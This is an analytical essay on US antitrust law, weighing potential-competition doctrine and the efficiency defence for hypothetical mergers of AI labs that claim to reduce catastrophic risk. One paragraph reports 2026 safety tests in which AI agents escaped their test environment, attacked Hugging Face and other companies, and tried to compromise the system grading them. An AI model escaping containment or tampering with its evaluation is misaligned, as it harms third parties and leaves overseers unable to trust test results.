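The Supreme Court shaped the doctrine in a handful of cases, and the government did badly in them. In *United States v. Falstaff Brewing* (1973), Falstaff, the country's fourth-largest brewer, had bought the leading seller of beer in New England, where it sold none. The trial judge accepted that Falstaff would never have entered New England except by buying a brewery. The Supreme Court sent the case back because he had not considered whether the apparent threat of Falstaff's entry had made local brewers compete harder. He then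 found too little evidence of that, and Falstaff won again.

The Agencies' first test follows the conditions the Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Marine Bancorporation* (1974). A Seattle bank wanted to buy a bank across the state in Spokane, where three banks held about 92% of deposits. State law severely restricted how an outside bank could enter and expand there, and the Court held that the government had not shown another feasible way to enter that was likely to make the market less concentrated. The Court has never decided whether a merger can be unlawful solely because it removes future competition.

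Lower courts have mostly accepted the theory but made it hard to prove. In 1977, one federal appeals court demanded "clear proof" that the firm would have entered the market, and another rejected as too vague an FTC finding that a British industrial gas company would "eventually" have come to the United States. The FTC won in 1981 against a joint venture that kept Yamaha from selling outboard motors independently in America. In a Westlaw Today article, lawyers whose firm helped defeat the FTC in the Meta case discussed below counted only one government win on actual potential competition since 1973.

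In that case the FTC tried to stop Meta, which makes virtual-reality headsets, from buying Within, the developer of a fitness app for them. The FTC argued that Meta would otherwise have built its own, perhaps by adapting its game Beat Saber with the exercise company Peloton. Judge Edward Davila agreed that the market was concentrated. He rejected Meta's demand for clear proof but took a "reasonable probability" of entry to mean a likelihood noticeably greater than 50%.

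The FTC couldn't meet that standard. Meta had the money and the engineers, but a fitness app also needs expertise in exercise and a studio that regularly produces new classes. According to Legal Dive, the judge found that enthusiasm for the Peloton idea had "slowed down" before Meta decided to buy Within. He also found that the objective evidence did not support a reasonable probability that firms in the market saw Meta as a potential entrant. After losing at the start of February 2023, the FTC did not appeal and paused its in-house case, and Meta completed the purchase. Cernak (2023), an antitrust lawyer, thought the ruling was not a complete loss for the FTC because the judge had accepted much of its legal argument.

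Later that year the Agencies kept the phrase "reasonable probability" in the Guidelines without giving it a number. Their sliding scale is hard to reconcile with a fixed minimum above 50%. The economic case for the scale is that a small chance of a large loss can matter more than a certain small loss. If Lab E's entry would save customers $2 billion a year, a 30% chance of entry has an expected value of $600 million a year.

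The case for a higher minimum is that almost any AI startup has some chance of becoming a serious competitor. If a 10% chance were enough, the leading labs could hardly buy any of them, and investors who rely on selling startups might fund fewer. Lab A could also be the only company able to use Lab E's work. A judge following *Meta/Within* would be more likely than the Agencies to accept these points, so the government might block a deal in negotiations with evidence that would be too weak to win at trial.

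### Products that nobody sells yet

Lab E might also be preparing to enter a market that does not exist yet. The Agencies say in a footnote that a merger can eliminate a potential entrant even if the future market has no commercial products and nobody can measure its concentration in the usual way. In that case, they count the firms with equivalent capabilities and incentives. If there are few, they expect the market to be concentrated once sales begin.

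Suppose no lab yet sells an AI system that can run a research project for months without supervision, and only Labs A, B and E could build one within two years. No lab has a market share yet, but Lab A's purchase of Lab E would cut the number of likely sellers from three to two. If all three would have had equal sales and the merged lab kept both shares, the HHI would rise from 3,333 to 5,556. Lab A could not defend the deal by pointing out that Lab E has no sales, because Lab A has none in that market either. A better defense would be to show that other developers were just as close to building such a system.

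The footnote removes an excuse that every lab without a released model could otherwise use, but it doesn't make the future easier to predict. Labs decide what to build as they learn what their models can do, so Lab A could argue that the Agencies had defined the future market to include only the three labs so that they could object to the deal.

In January 2026 the FTC won a case about unreleased products without proving that anyone would enter the market. *Federal Trade Commission v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned devices for severe aortic regurgitation, a heart valve disease that affects more than 100,000 Americans. The only approved treatment was open-heart surgery, but JC Medical and JenaValve had begun trials of devices that replace the valve through a catheter. Edwards had recently bought JC Medical and wanted to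 buy JenaValve too. Judge Rudolph Contreras granted a preliminary injunction on 9 January, and Edwards abandoned the $945 million deal, according to Freshfields' *Key Drivers for the FTC’s First Merger Victory* (2026).

An analysis in Law360 explains that under a potential competition theory, the FTC would have had to show a reasonable probability of entry for both devices, but the judge instead found that the deal would reduce competition already under way in research, development and commercialisation. The companies were competing over speed to market, clinical testing, the range of valve sizes and the kinds of patient they could treat. They also competed modestly on price, over the costs they recovered from hospitals taking part in the trials.

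Deal 3 could fit this theory well if Labs A and E were watching each other's training runs or competing for the same early customers. The government would then rely on Guideline 2, and whether Lab E would ever launch would matter much less. Speed is again a problem for the safety argument, because Lab A would be telling a court that the purpose of the deal was to reduce the incentive to accelerate. The judge, quoted in a Network Law Review article, worried that the purchase would reduce Edwards' "current incentive to accelerate the development" of its device.

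The ruling is a limited precedent for AI. Quillian and Nabili had named *Edwards* as one of two cases that might show how judges would treat the Agencies' newer theories, but the FTC won it on evidence of existing rivalry, and under an old procedure that required less proof than it would need now. The article in the Network Law Review adds that the FTC could not use the presumption against firms with 30% of a market when the overlapping products were unfinished.

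Medical devices are also easier to follow than AI models. They treat a defined disease and need official approval, so everyone knew which two companies were close. Frontier labs can train models in secret and may never sell them. Weil's *FTC's first successful judicial challenge to a pipeline-to-pipeline merger* says it remains unclear how far off a launch can be before a court won't intervene. Edwards expected to launch its device in 2029 at the earliest, and a three-year wait would be very long for an AI lab.

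### Would Lab E have entered?

For Deal 3, suppose Lab E has raised $5 billion and has $3 billion left. It rents enough chips for another two years. It employs 150 researchers, several of whom have trained frontier models, but no salespeople. Training a frontier model costs $2 billion, as before.

| Kind of evidence | What suggests entry | What suggests Lab E would stay out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective: money | It can pay for one more frontier model | Only $1 billion would remain to run the model for customers |
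| Objective: computing power | The chips are already under contract | Chips that serve customers can't train the next model |
| Objective: staff and technology | The models exist, and the team can improve them | It has no sales or support staff and has never sold anything |
| Objective: recognition by the industry | Large companies have asked for access | Some customers regard it as a research institute |
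| Subjective: plans | A board paper compares a 2027 launch with a sale to Lab A | Its mission is safety, and the board set no launch date |

The Agencies start with the objective evidence, which is fairly strong. Sales staff are much easier to find than people who can train a frontier model, so Lab E is better placed than Meta was when it lacked a fitness studio. Lab E could also sell through a cloud company's catalogue and leave billing and support to that company. The Agencies consider what a firm could do with partners other than its prospective buyer.

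Lab E can afford to enter once, but it will need income or new investors before it can train another model, so it has an incentive to sell something soon. For the same reason, Lab A could argue that Lab E would have run out of money before competing seriously. The Agencies would test that argument by asking whether anyone else would have funded Lab E.

The board paper could be the most important document in the case. The Agencies say that if a company considered entering independently as an alternative to merging, this generally suggests that entry was reasonably probable. Lab A would reply that a careful board considers every option and that this option had no budget. The date of the paper would matter too. If Lab E dropped its launch plan before Lab A approached it, the decision was probably sincere, but dropping the plan during the negotiations would look like preparation for the merger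 review.

If Lab E entered, the government could more easily meet the second part of the test. The market is highly concentrated, so the Agencies would treat the benefits of entry as significant, and a 10% share would make Lab E larger than Lab D. To show otherwise, Lab A would need direct evidence that Lab E's models were too specialised or too expensive for most customers.

Lab A's better reply would be that other entrants could take Lab E's place. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports The Economist's count of 29 independent research labs founded in two years, which have raised $23 billion between them. If ten of them were as capable as Lab E, losing one would hardly matter. But they have raised an average of about $800 million each, which would not pay for a single $2 billion training run. The Agencies would compare each lab's computing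 power and experience, and might find very few equivalent entrants.

Lab A's safety argument would give the government much of its case on perceived competition. If Lab A says that Lab E's unreleased models push it to take more risks, it admits that Lab E already influences its decisions. Lab A could object that this influence is harmful, since the Guidelines describe pressure that improves products, and skipping tests makes its product worse. That would be a good answer if Lab E's influence had only led Lab A to skip tests. But if Lab A had also cut prices or trained a better model because of Lab E, customers would lose those benefits after the merger.

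### A lab that promises not to compete

Lab E's mission makes it harder to predict than an ordinary startup. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the clearest real example. Its website says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Singh puts its reported funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SSI reached a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue or product, and had published no research two years after its founding.

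Much of the objective evidence the Agencies look for is present in SSI's case. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that SSI had also secured access to Nvidia's newest computing platform. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and Sutskever refused, so a purchase like Deal 3 is plausible.

SSI intends to have a product, but only after it has built safe superintelligence. A court that rejects "eventual" entry might find this too remote. The plan may also be changing. The investor Gavin Baker said in early August 2026 that SSI meant to release its first model that month. Later in August, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, said he had been trying what he called the most important model of the year, but he did not name it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*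 (2026) also suggested that a launch might be near. Singh's article, from October, mentions no release.

Rumours like these would be weak evidence of what SSI planned, and the Agencies could demand its internal documents instead. The rumours would be better evidence of how others saw SSI. If Lab E's competitors had read similar reports and brought a release forward, the Agencies would have a good case on perceived potential competition even if the reported launch never happened.

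Other research labs would be easier to classify. Thinking Machines Lab already sells a service for customising AI models, so it operates in a neighbouring market and knows some of the customers. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit that studies safety mechanisms, would have much less reason to sell a frontier model.

A large valuation is weaker evidence of probable entry than it seems. Investors might value Lab E at $30 billion because they see a 60% chance that it will be worth $50 billion, or a 10% chance that it will be worth $300 billion. Either would suggest a strong incentive to enter, but only the first comes close to Judge Davila's standard. Some investors may instead expect a larger lab to buy the company for its team.

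Promises to stop competing are harder still. Suppose Lab E has said, as OpenAI did in 2018, that it will stop competing if a safer project gets close to AGI first, and there is a 40% chance that this happens before Lab E launches. If it does, there is a 10% chance that Lab E breaks its promise and enters anyway. Otherwise, the chance of entry is 70%. The overall chance of entry is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 70%, or 46%, compared with 70% without the promise. The promise therefore lowers the chance of entry from above *Meta/Within*'s minimum to below it, but 46% is still well above the 25% in the first table.

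The result depends heavily on how likely Lab E is to keep its word, and OpenAI's recent record shows how hard that is to judge. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. It also says that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access, resumed training, and released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was already selling models, so it was not a potential entrant. But its pause was real and still lasted only weeks, so the Agencies could reasonably treat a similar promise by Lab E as a likely delay.

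The agencies could consider how hard a lab's promise to stay out of the market would be to break. A sentence on a website that the board can delete is weak evidence. A restriction in a non-profit's charter, which a state attorney general can enforce, is much stronger, as is a history of turning down customers when money was short. Counting every promise in full would lead all startups that hoped to sell themselves to adopt one, while counting none would mean treating a lab that sincerely meant to stay out of the market like one that was about to launch.

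Lab A's case would be strongest if Lab E's promise not to sell its models was both sincere and binding. Customers would then never have had those models without the deal, so the purchase would take no future product away from them and might give them one. But Lab A would have to explain why it was willing to release models that Lab E had considered too dangerous to sell.

### The same entrant as a defence

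Labs A and B might defend Deal 1 by arguing that Lab E would soon replace the competition they were ending. The Department of Justice explains why this defence can fail even if the Agencies would object to losing Lab E in Deal 3. The defence requires Lab E's entry to be timely, likely and sufficient to replace Lab B, whereas the Agencies can challenge Deal 3 by showing only that losing Lab E may substantially lessen competition.

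In Deal 3, the Agencies could treat the 46% chance that Lab E will enter as a serious risk of losing a competitor. Without contradicting themselves, they could also argue in Deal 1 that the 54% chance it won't enter is a serious risk that no replacement arrives.

Even if Lab E were certain to enter, its size would be a problem for the defence. If it took 10% of sales, drawing customers from every lab in proportion to that lab's size, the HHI after Deal 1 would fall from 4,696 to 3,904, still far above the original 2,596. The lowest the HHI could fall this way is about 3,195, with Lab E at 32%. To bring it back to 2,596, Lab E would have to win its customers mainly from the merged lab.

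If Deals 1 and 3 come up in the same year, Lab A would be describing Lab E as a formidable newcomer in Deal 1 and as a research institute with no commercial plans in Deal 3, and the Agencies would have both sets of documents. The government could also face a problem. If it persuaded a judge in Deal 3 that Lab E was more than 50% likely to enter, as *Meta/Within* requires, Labs A and B would quote that finding in Deal 1. The government would then have to win Deal 1 by arguing that Lab E's entry would be too slow or too small to replace the lost competition.

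## Test whether reduced risk counts as a benefit

Labs A and B can't count on Lab E to replace the competition that Deal 1 would end, so their defence would depend on the merger's possible benefits. Suppose they claim that merging would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years from 10% to 8%. These numbers are invented, and the race models give only qualified support to the idea that having fewer labs lowers the risk. The Agencies would assess the claim under section 3.3 of the Guidelines, which covers procompetitive efficiencies, or benefits that strengthen competition.

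### The conditions in section 3.3

The Agencies begin with the Supreme Court's statement in *Procter & Gamble* that possible economies are no defence to an illegal merger. They still consider efficiencies as rebuttal evidence. They give no credit to vague or speculative claims, or to benefits outside the relevant market that would not prevent a lessening of competition inside it. A benefit is a "cognizable efficiency" only if it meets all of these conditions:

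- **Merger specificity:** the benefits to competition are substantial, and the firms have no way to get them except through this merger. The Agencies consider whether the firms could get the benefits through internal growth, a contract, a merger with someone else or a partial merger of the relevant assets.
- **Verifiability:** the benefits are verifiable and someone has verified them, using a reliable method and evidence that does not depend on the subjective predictions of the merging parties or their agents.
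- **Prevents a reduction in competition:** credible evidence shows that the benefits will soon remove the danger that the merger poses to competition in the relevant market. Benefits that only the merging firms enjoy don't count.
- **Not anticompetitive:** the benefits do not result from an "anticompetitive worsening of terms for the merged firm's trading partners", such as its customers, suppliers and workers.

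Benefits that pass must also be large and likely enough that the merger threatens no substantial lessening of competition in any relevant market.

*Procompetitive Effects of Mergers in the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Asker, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) finds that only the last condition has changed much since 2010. Under that condition, the Agencies used to exclude benefits from anticompetitive cuts in output or service, and they now look at the terms offered to every trading partner. They also dropped a statement that they would use their discretion to consider some benefits outside the relevant market.

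The Agencies also say that if a merger may tend to create a monopoly, even cognizable efficiencies can't justify it unless they would stop the monopoly from forming. It is debatable whether Deal 1 is such a merger. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly and doubted that 60% or 64% was. The merged lab would have 65%, but the government would only have to show that the merger may tend to create a monopoly. The labs' own theory weakens their case, because in the 2013 race model the claimed benefit grows as the market gets closer to monopoly, where the Agencies are least willing to accept it.

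### Where the two percentage points come from

A merged lab could be safer because it releases models more slowly, or because it does better safety work. Suppose the two-point fall divides like this:

| Source of the fall | Size | Could the labs get it without merging? | Does it come from lost competition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower releases, because A and B no longer fear each other | 1.5 points | Only in part | Yes |
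| Shared safety staff, computing power and test results | 0.5 points | Mostly, by contract | No |

The slower releases would probably fail the condition that a benefit must not be anticompetitive. By the labs' own account, Lab A would test a model for eight weeks instead of three only because Lab B was no longer about to launch, and customers would wait five weeks longer for it. The labs could reply that a later but better-tested model is not a worse deal. That would be persuasive if Lab A would have chosen the longer tests while still competing with Lab B, but in that case the longer tests wouldn't require the merger.

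The other half of the point is more promising. Asker and colleagues describe two trucking companies that often send half-empty trucks along the same route. If they merged, they could fill one truck and employ fewer drivers. That saving is a real efficiency, even though it hurts the drivers. If the merged company also used its power as an employer to push wages down further, the extra saving would be anticompetitive, but an outsider would see fewer drivers on lower pay in both cases.

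Two labs that each run the same safety tests are a bit like the half-empty trucks. A merged lab could run the tests once and use the spare researchers to look for dangers that neither lab had time to study. A reviewer would again have trouble telling the two effects apart, because better safety work and a loss of rivalry could both lead to longer testing.

### Who could verify it?

The Agencies don't rely on predictions from the merging parties or their agents, so the people who know the models best can't settle the matter. A consultant the labs paid to produce the 8% figure wouldn't be much better.

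Past disasters can't supply the number either. The law firm Baker Botts points out, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Even a long record of disasters might not help much. To tell a 10% chance from an 8% chance by counting, a researcher would need about 3,200 markets where the leading labs had merged and 3,200 where they hadn't. (This assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

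The labs could instead break the risk into parts. Suppose there is a 25% chance that some lab releases a model with a dangerous flaw, and a 40% chance that the flaw then leads to catastrophe, for a total risk of 10%. If longer tests reduced the first figure to 20%, the total would fall to 8%. Release records and test results provide some evidence about the first figure. The second is mostly guesswork, and if it were 4%, the merger would lower the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%. Published starting points vary just as widely. Gan's main case uses 75%.

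Safety evaluations in 2026 produced good evidence of what models can do. During a cybersecurity test in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for its test, and that Anthropic's models hacked three companies because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

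These incidents are strong evidence that models can break into real systems and that labs can lose control of a test. It is much harder to infer from them how often a released model would do the same with its safeguards on. A good score is also less reassuring if the model may have tampered with the grading. Even reliable evaluations of models would not test the merging labs' claim, which is about how two companies would behave under one board.

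Evidence about the labs' decisions would be more useful. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could check whether Lab A shortened its tests whenever Lab B was close, and what the shorter tests missed. This might convince the Agencies that the two labs are racing, but it wouldn't show by how many percentage points five more weeks of testing would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

People who want a slower pace have run into the same problem. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers tying the pace of development to each company's level of risk. It says this would be ideal if done well, but that assessing risk is subjective, which leaves more room for government malice or incompetence. In a merger case, the Agencies don't credit a benefit if there is no reliable method for verifying it.

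### Could the labs get the benefit without merging?

The labs would also have to show that they could not achieve the same reduction in risk without merging. In a footnote, the Agencies say that a benefit two firms could achieve by contract is not merger-specific, unless there is evidence that the contract would be impractical. If other measures would bring the risk down to 9.2%, the labs could claim only the remaining 1.2-point reduction as a benefit of the merger.

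A lab can slow down on its own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and stopped work on its next Astra model for a time. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September and had resumed by November.

Labs A and B would reply that these pauses were short, that they came after something had gone wrong, and that rivals were free to carry on. This reply has some support. A Lawfare article quotes Anthropic as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". In Gan's model, too, rivals slow down only partly when one lab holds back.

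The reply is a good argument against relying on voluntary pauses, but it also weakens the case for the merger. A pause by the merged lab would still be unilateral with respect to Lab C, and the merged lab would still have to decide whether it could risk waiting.

Outside evaluators working in each lab could warn its board about a dangerous model and reassure each lab that the other wasn't secretly cutting corners. If Lab A skips tests mainly because it suspects that Lab B does, the evaluators might achieve much of what the merger would. They would do less if Lab A mainly wants to launch first. Either way, the labs would remain separate companies, so the Agencies would expect them to explain why they hadn't tried this.

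A law could slow every American lab at once, which the merger can't do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also require developers to undergo review by independent verification organisations. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that the bill's sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November.

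Anthropic's own draft bill is narrower in one respect. According to Baker Botts, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could ask only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind.

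A bill that may never pass is a weak alternative to a merger that the labs could complete next year. But if Congress did pass one, the labs could credit less of the reduction in risk to the merger. Suppose the law cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, and the merger then cut it to 6.5%. The merger's benefit would shrink from 2 percentage points to half a point, while the harm to competition stayed the same.

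### Safety cooperation between separate labs

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead, a legal scholar who favours adapting antitrust policy to AI safety, lists joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources as ways for labs to reduce risk together. These measures cover most of the half-point from shared safety work. Some of this already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not members, and argues that fear of antitrust liability has deterred useful cooperation.

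Enforcers from both parties have said that labs don't need an exemption for this. Their remarks, which an article on Mondaq collects, came in the days after Amodei's essay in September 2026:

- **Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman,** said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He was giving his personal opinion, The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports, and he worried that established companies were asking for barriers to keep out challengers.
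- **Stanley Woodward, who was running the DOJ's Antitrust Division,** suggested that existing law had room for safety cooperation. Any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", he said.
- **Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the Guidelines,** argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous products and that AI had no exemption from them.
- **Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division at the time,** said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. He added that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

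Government lawyers would quote all of this in Deal 1. If the labs may lawfully share safety work as competitors, they don't need to merge to do it.

The labs' best answer is that sharing test results differs from agreeing on a pace. In 2014 the Agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without antitrust trouble. The article on Mondaq explains that this helps labs exchange warnings about a model's weaknesses. The 2014 statement doesn't settle whether labs may agree on release dates or training limits.

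A lab that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the DOJ in a business review request, and the division will say whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Just Security says these reviews and the FTC's advisory opinions often take months, a serious drawback for labs that need to respond to a new danger. Under the previous administration, the Agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (Perlman, 2026) reported in February that they planned to write new ones. In September, Woodward's division was also considering guidance on AI safety.

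Two labs would therefore face a months-long review whether they proposed a limited agreement or a merger, but the agreement is much easier to undo if it turns out badly.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), written by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would create an exemption that goes further than any of these officials want. Companies could share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI to reduce them. The risks include theft by hostile countries, help with making weapons, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement.

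Before agreeing to a delay, the companies would have to tell the head of the Antitrust Division which risk they were worried about and how far the restriction would go. They wouldn't need approval, and the notice would stay confidential. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served any other purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the agreement by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk.

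Under that last provision, a court would decide the hardest part of the safety claim, but the government would bear the burden of proof. The court would have to compare the risk with and without a slowdown, using much the same evidence that the Agencies would find inadequate in a merger review.

The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) describes the bill as a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences, mainly against China. The bill's text also covers agreements to delay training. It would still give Deal 1 little protection, because a merger combines the two labs' sales, staff and profits, so Labs A and B could hardly prove that its exclusive purpose was safety.

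If Congress passed the bill, Deal 1 would be harder to defend, because Labs A and B could lawfully slow down together without merging. If Congress does nothing, they can argue that the only contract that would give them the same benefit might be illegal, and the Agencies could hardly fault them for not signing it. But the labs would then be arguing that the merger does through ownership what they may not do by agreement, which again raises the condition that a benefit must not come from lost competition.

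It is uncertain whether an exemption will pass. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt in September, and *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) described resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

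### Safety as quality

Even if the labs got past all these problems, they would still have to connect a lower risk of catastrophe to competition in the relevant market, most naturally through product quality. Asker and colleagues argue that economists should count better quality as well as lower costs, and give the example of two mobile phone companies that combine their networks and offer faster service. Labs A and B would argue that a safer model is also an improvement in quality.

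This argument is reasonable for everyday safety. A business wants a coding agent that doesn't delete its files or attack other companies' servers, and can compare suppliers' track records. If the merged lab's agents were visibly more reliable, Lab C would have to improve its own or lose customers.

Suppose each of the market's 100 million customers would pay $50 a year for the two-point fall in catastrophic risk. The benefit to them would be $5 billion a year. If the merged lab raised its prices by 10%, its customers would pay at most $1.3 billion more on $13 billion of sales. On these figures, customers as a group would gain much more than they lost.

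But no customer can buy that protection by choosing the merged lab's model. Someone who chooses Lab C's model benefits just as much, and one person's choice makes almost no difference to the risk. Reducing the risk therefore doesn't win the merged lab customers or put pressure on Lab C to respond, so the benefit wouldn't prevent a reduction in competition even if every customer valued it at $50. The labs also couldn't verify the $50 from customers' purchases, so they would have to rely on surveys.

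The U.S. Department of Justice makes a similar point by quoting a 2015 appeals court ruling against a hospital merger in Idaho. The court said better service to patients was not enough, because the hospital had to show that the prediction of harm to competition was wrong.

### Safety as a benefit to everyone

The labs could argue more directly that the benefit goes to the whole world. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, reducing its probability by two percentage points would save 20 million lives on average. A $1.3 billion price increase is trivial by comparison. Anyone who accepts the labs' numbers should find this a very strong moral argument.

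Reduced risk fails the section 3.3 test almost immediately, because most of the people the merger would save are not customers in the relevant market, and saving them would not preserve competition there. The 2010 guidelines left slightly more room, because the Agencies would sometimes consider benefits so closely linked to the relevant market that no partial remedy could preserve them. Labs A and B could have argued that the lower risk depended on combining the two labs, so selling off a division would lose it. But the Agencies had in mind efficiencies in other markets, and there is no market for a lower chance of catastrophe.

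The size of the stakes is also a reason for caution, because the result would depend on differences in risk far too small for anyone to measure. Suppose the merger cut the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, from 10% to 9.9999%. That would still save 1,000 lives on average, and at $10 million a life the benefit would be $10 billion, more than seven years of the price increase. Almost any merger of AI companies would pass such a test if the parties found an expert to support a tiny reduction. An expert for the other side could defeat the merger just as easily by estimating a tiny increase, perhaps because the merged lab would be a single point of failure.

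A government should care a great deal if it thinks a merger would cut the risk from 10% to 8%. But it would need a better way to estimate that reduction than an adversarial hearing between two companies that want to merge and an agency whose experts study prices and market shares.

### Safety as protection for the market itself

The cleverest argument is that preventing a catastrophe increases output. A destroyed market has no competition and no sales, so a merger that makes the market more likely to survive might protect competition. Reduced risk would then count as a benefit within the relevant market as well as a benefit to everyone.

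The arithmetic is less helpful than it seems. Suppose the market would produce 100 units of output if it survived. Its chance of surviving is 90% without the merger, which gives an expected output of 90, and 92% with the merger.

| Fall in output because of the merger | Expected output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 92.0 |
| 1% | 91.1 |
| 2.2% | 90.0 |
| 5% | 87.4 |
| 10% | 82.8 |

The argument works only if the merger reduces output by less than about 2.2%. That is very little for a deal that creates a firm with 65% of sales and is meant to release models more slowly. Timing is a bigger problem, because the Agencies look for benefits that prevent the harm within a short time. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the merger raises expected output by only about 0.2% in the first year, while customers feel any loss of competition at once.

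The labs could say that a catastrophe would end far more than AI sales, but they would then be relying on benefits outside the market again. If they confine the argument to output, they can count only lost subscriptions, even for a catastrophe that ends the world.

The labs' argument can also be compared with the failing-firm defence, under which the Agencies may accept a merger if one of the firms would otherwise go out of business and its competition would disappear anyway. They require a grave probability of failure and evidence that no less harmful buyer is available. Labs A and B would instead be claiming that the whole market is at risk. A 10% chance over ten years is far from a grave probability in this sense, and their merger would still leave an 8% chance.

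Courts might be more receptive if the danger were immediate and specific. Suppose Lab B had lost control of a model that could disable the systems every lab relied on, and only Lab A's engineers could contain it. The merger would then protect competition, and evidence could show this. But lending the engineers under a contract would be quicker than merging.

### Should the rules be different?

Some critics think the Agencies are already too lenient with merging companies. Lande and Bush, in *The Efficiency Rebuttal in the New Merger Guidelines*, would abolish the efficiency rebuttal for all mergers between competitors. They argue that neither the wording and history of the Clayton Act nor modern economics supports it, and object that the Agencies exclude it only for the relatively unusual mergers that tend to create a monopoly. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated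 economic power, asked the Agencies in its *Recommendations to Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2023) to eliminate the rebuttal for presumptively illegal mergers.

The Open Markets Institute's rule would bar the safety argument for Deals 1 and 2, because the Agencies presume both to be illegal. It would allow the argument for Deal 3, which raises no presumption. Oddly, a leading lab could then make the safety argument when it buys a small research lab, but not when it merges with the rival it is racing.

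The best argument for a strict rule is that merging companies can almost always promise a benefit and rarely have to deliver it. But the rule would also block a merger whose benefit was proven and large, which is the best argument against it. Economists who follow Oliver Williamson's 1968 work would add up a merger's gains and losses regardless of who receives them, and by that measure a proven fall in risk from 10% to 8% would easily justify Deal 1.

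The European Commission takes a middle position in its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors. It can count environmental benefits to the wider public, but only if the consumers who pay for them overlap substantially with the people who benefit. A similar rule might help Labs A and B a little, since their customers would benefit from reduced risk along with everyone else. The labs would still have to prove the benefit and the need for the agreement.

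Others say the decision belongs to Congress. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court said the argument that competition itself is harmful was "properly addressed to Congress". Congress can hear from scientists, set conditions for every lab and revise them later, while a merger review covers only the two companies that filed. But Congress has been slow, and the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) had little faith in it. Most rejected a formal exemption and preferred guidance from the Agencies. One objected to weighing lost competition against other kinds of benefit, arguing that the Agencies lack the expertise and would soon face similar claims for many other causes.

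That objection is stronger for mergers than for agreements between separate labs. Officials can withdraw guidance that works badly, and labs can end an agreement to test models together, but merged labs are hard to separate once they have combined their researchers, computing power and models. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but even they discuss how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

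The Agencies could also accept the labs' argument without changing any rule, by not suing. Asker and colleagues note that the Agencies still describe their enforcement decisions as matters of discretion and judgment. Officials who privately believed the 8% figure could close the investigation of Deal 1 without ever having to defend the figure in public. State attorneys general and customers could still sue, and the labs would then have to prove the figure to a judge.

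## Compare how safety and security arguments have fared before

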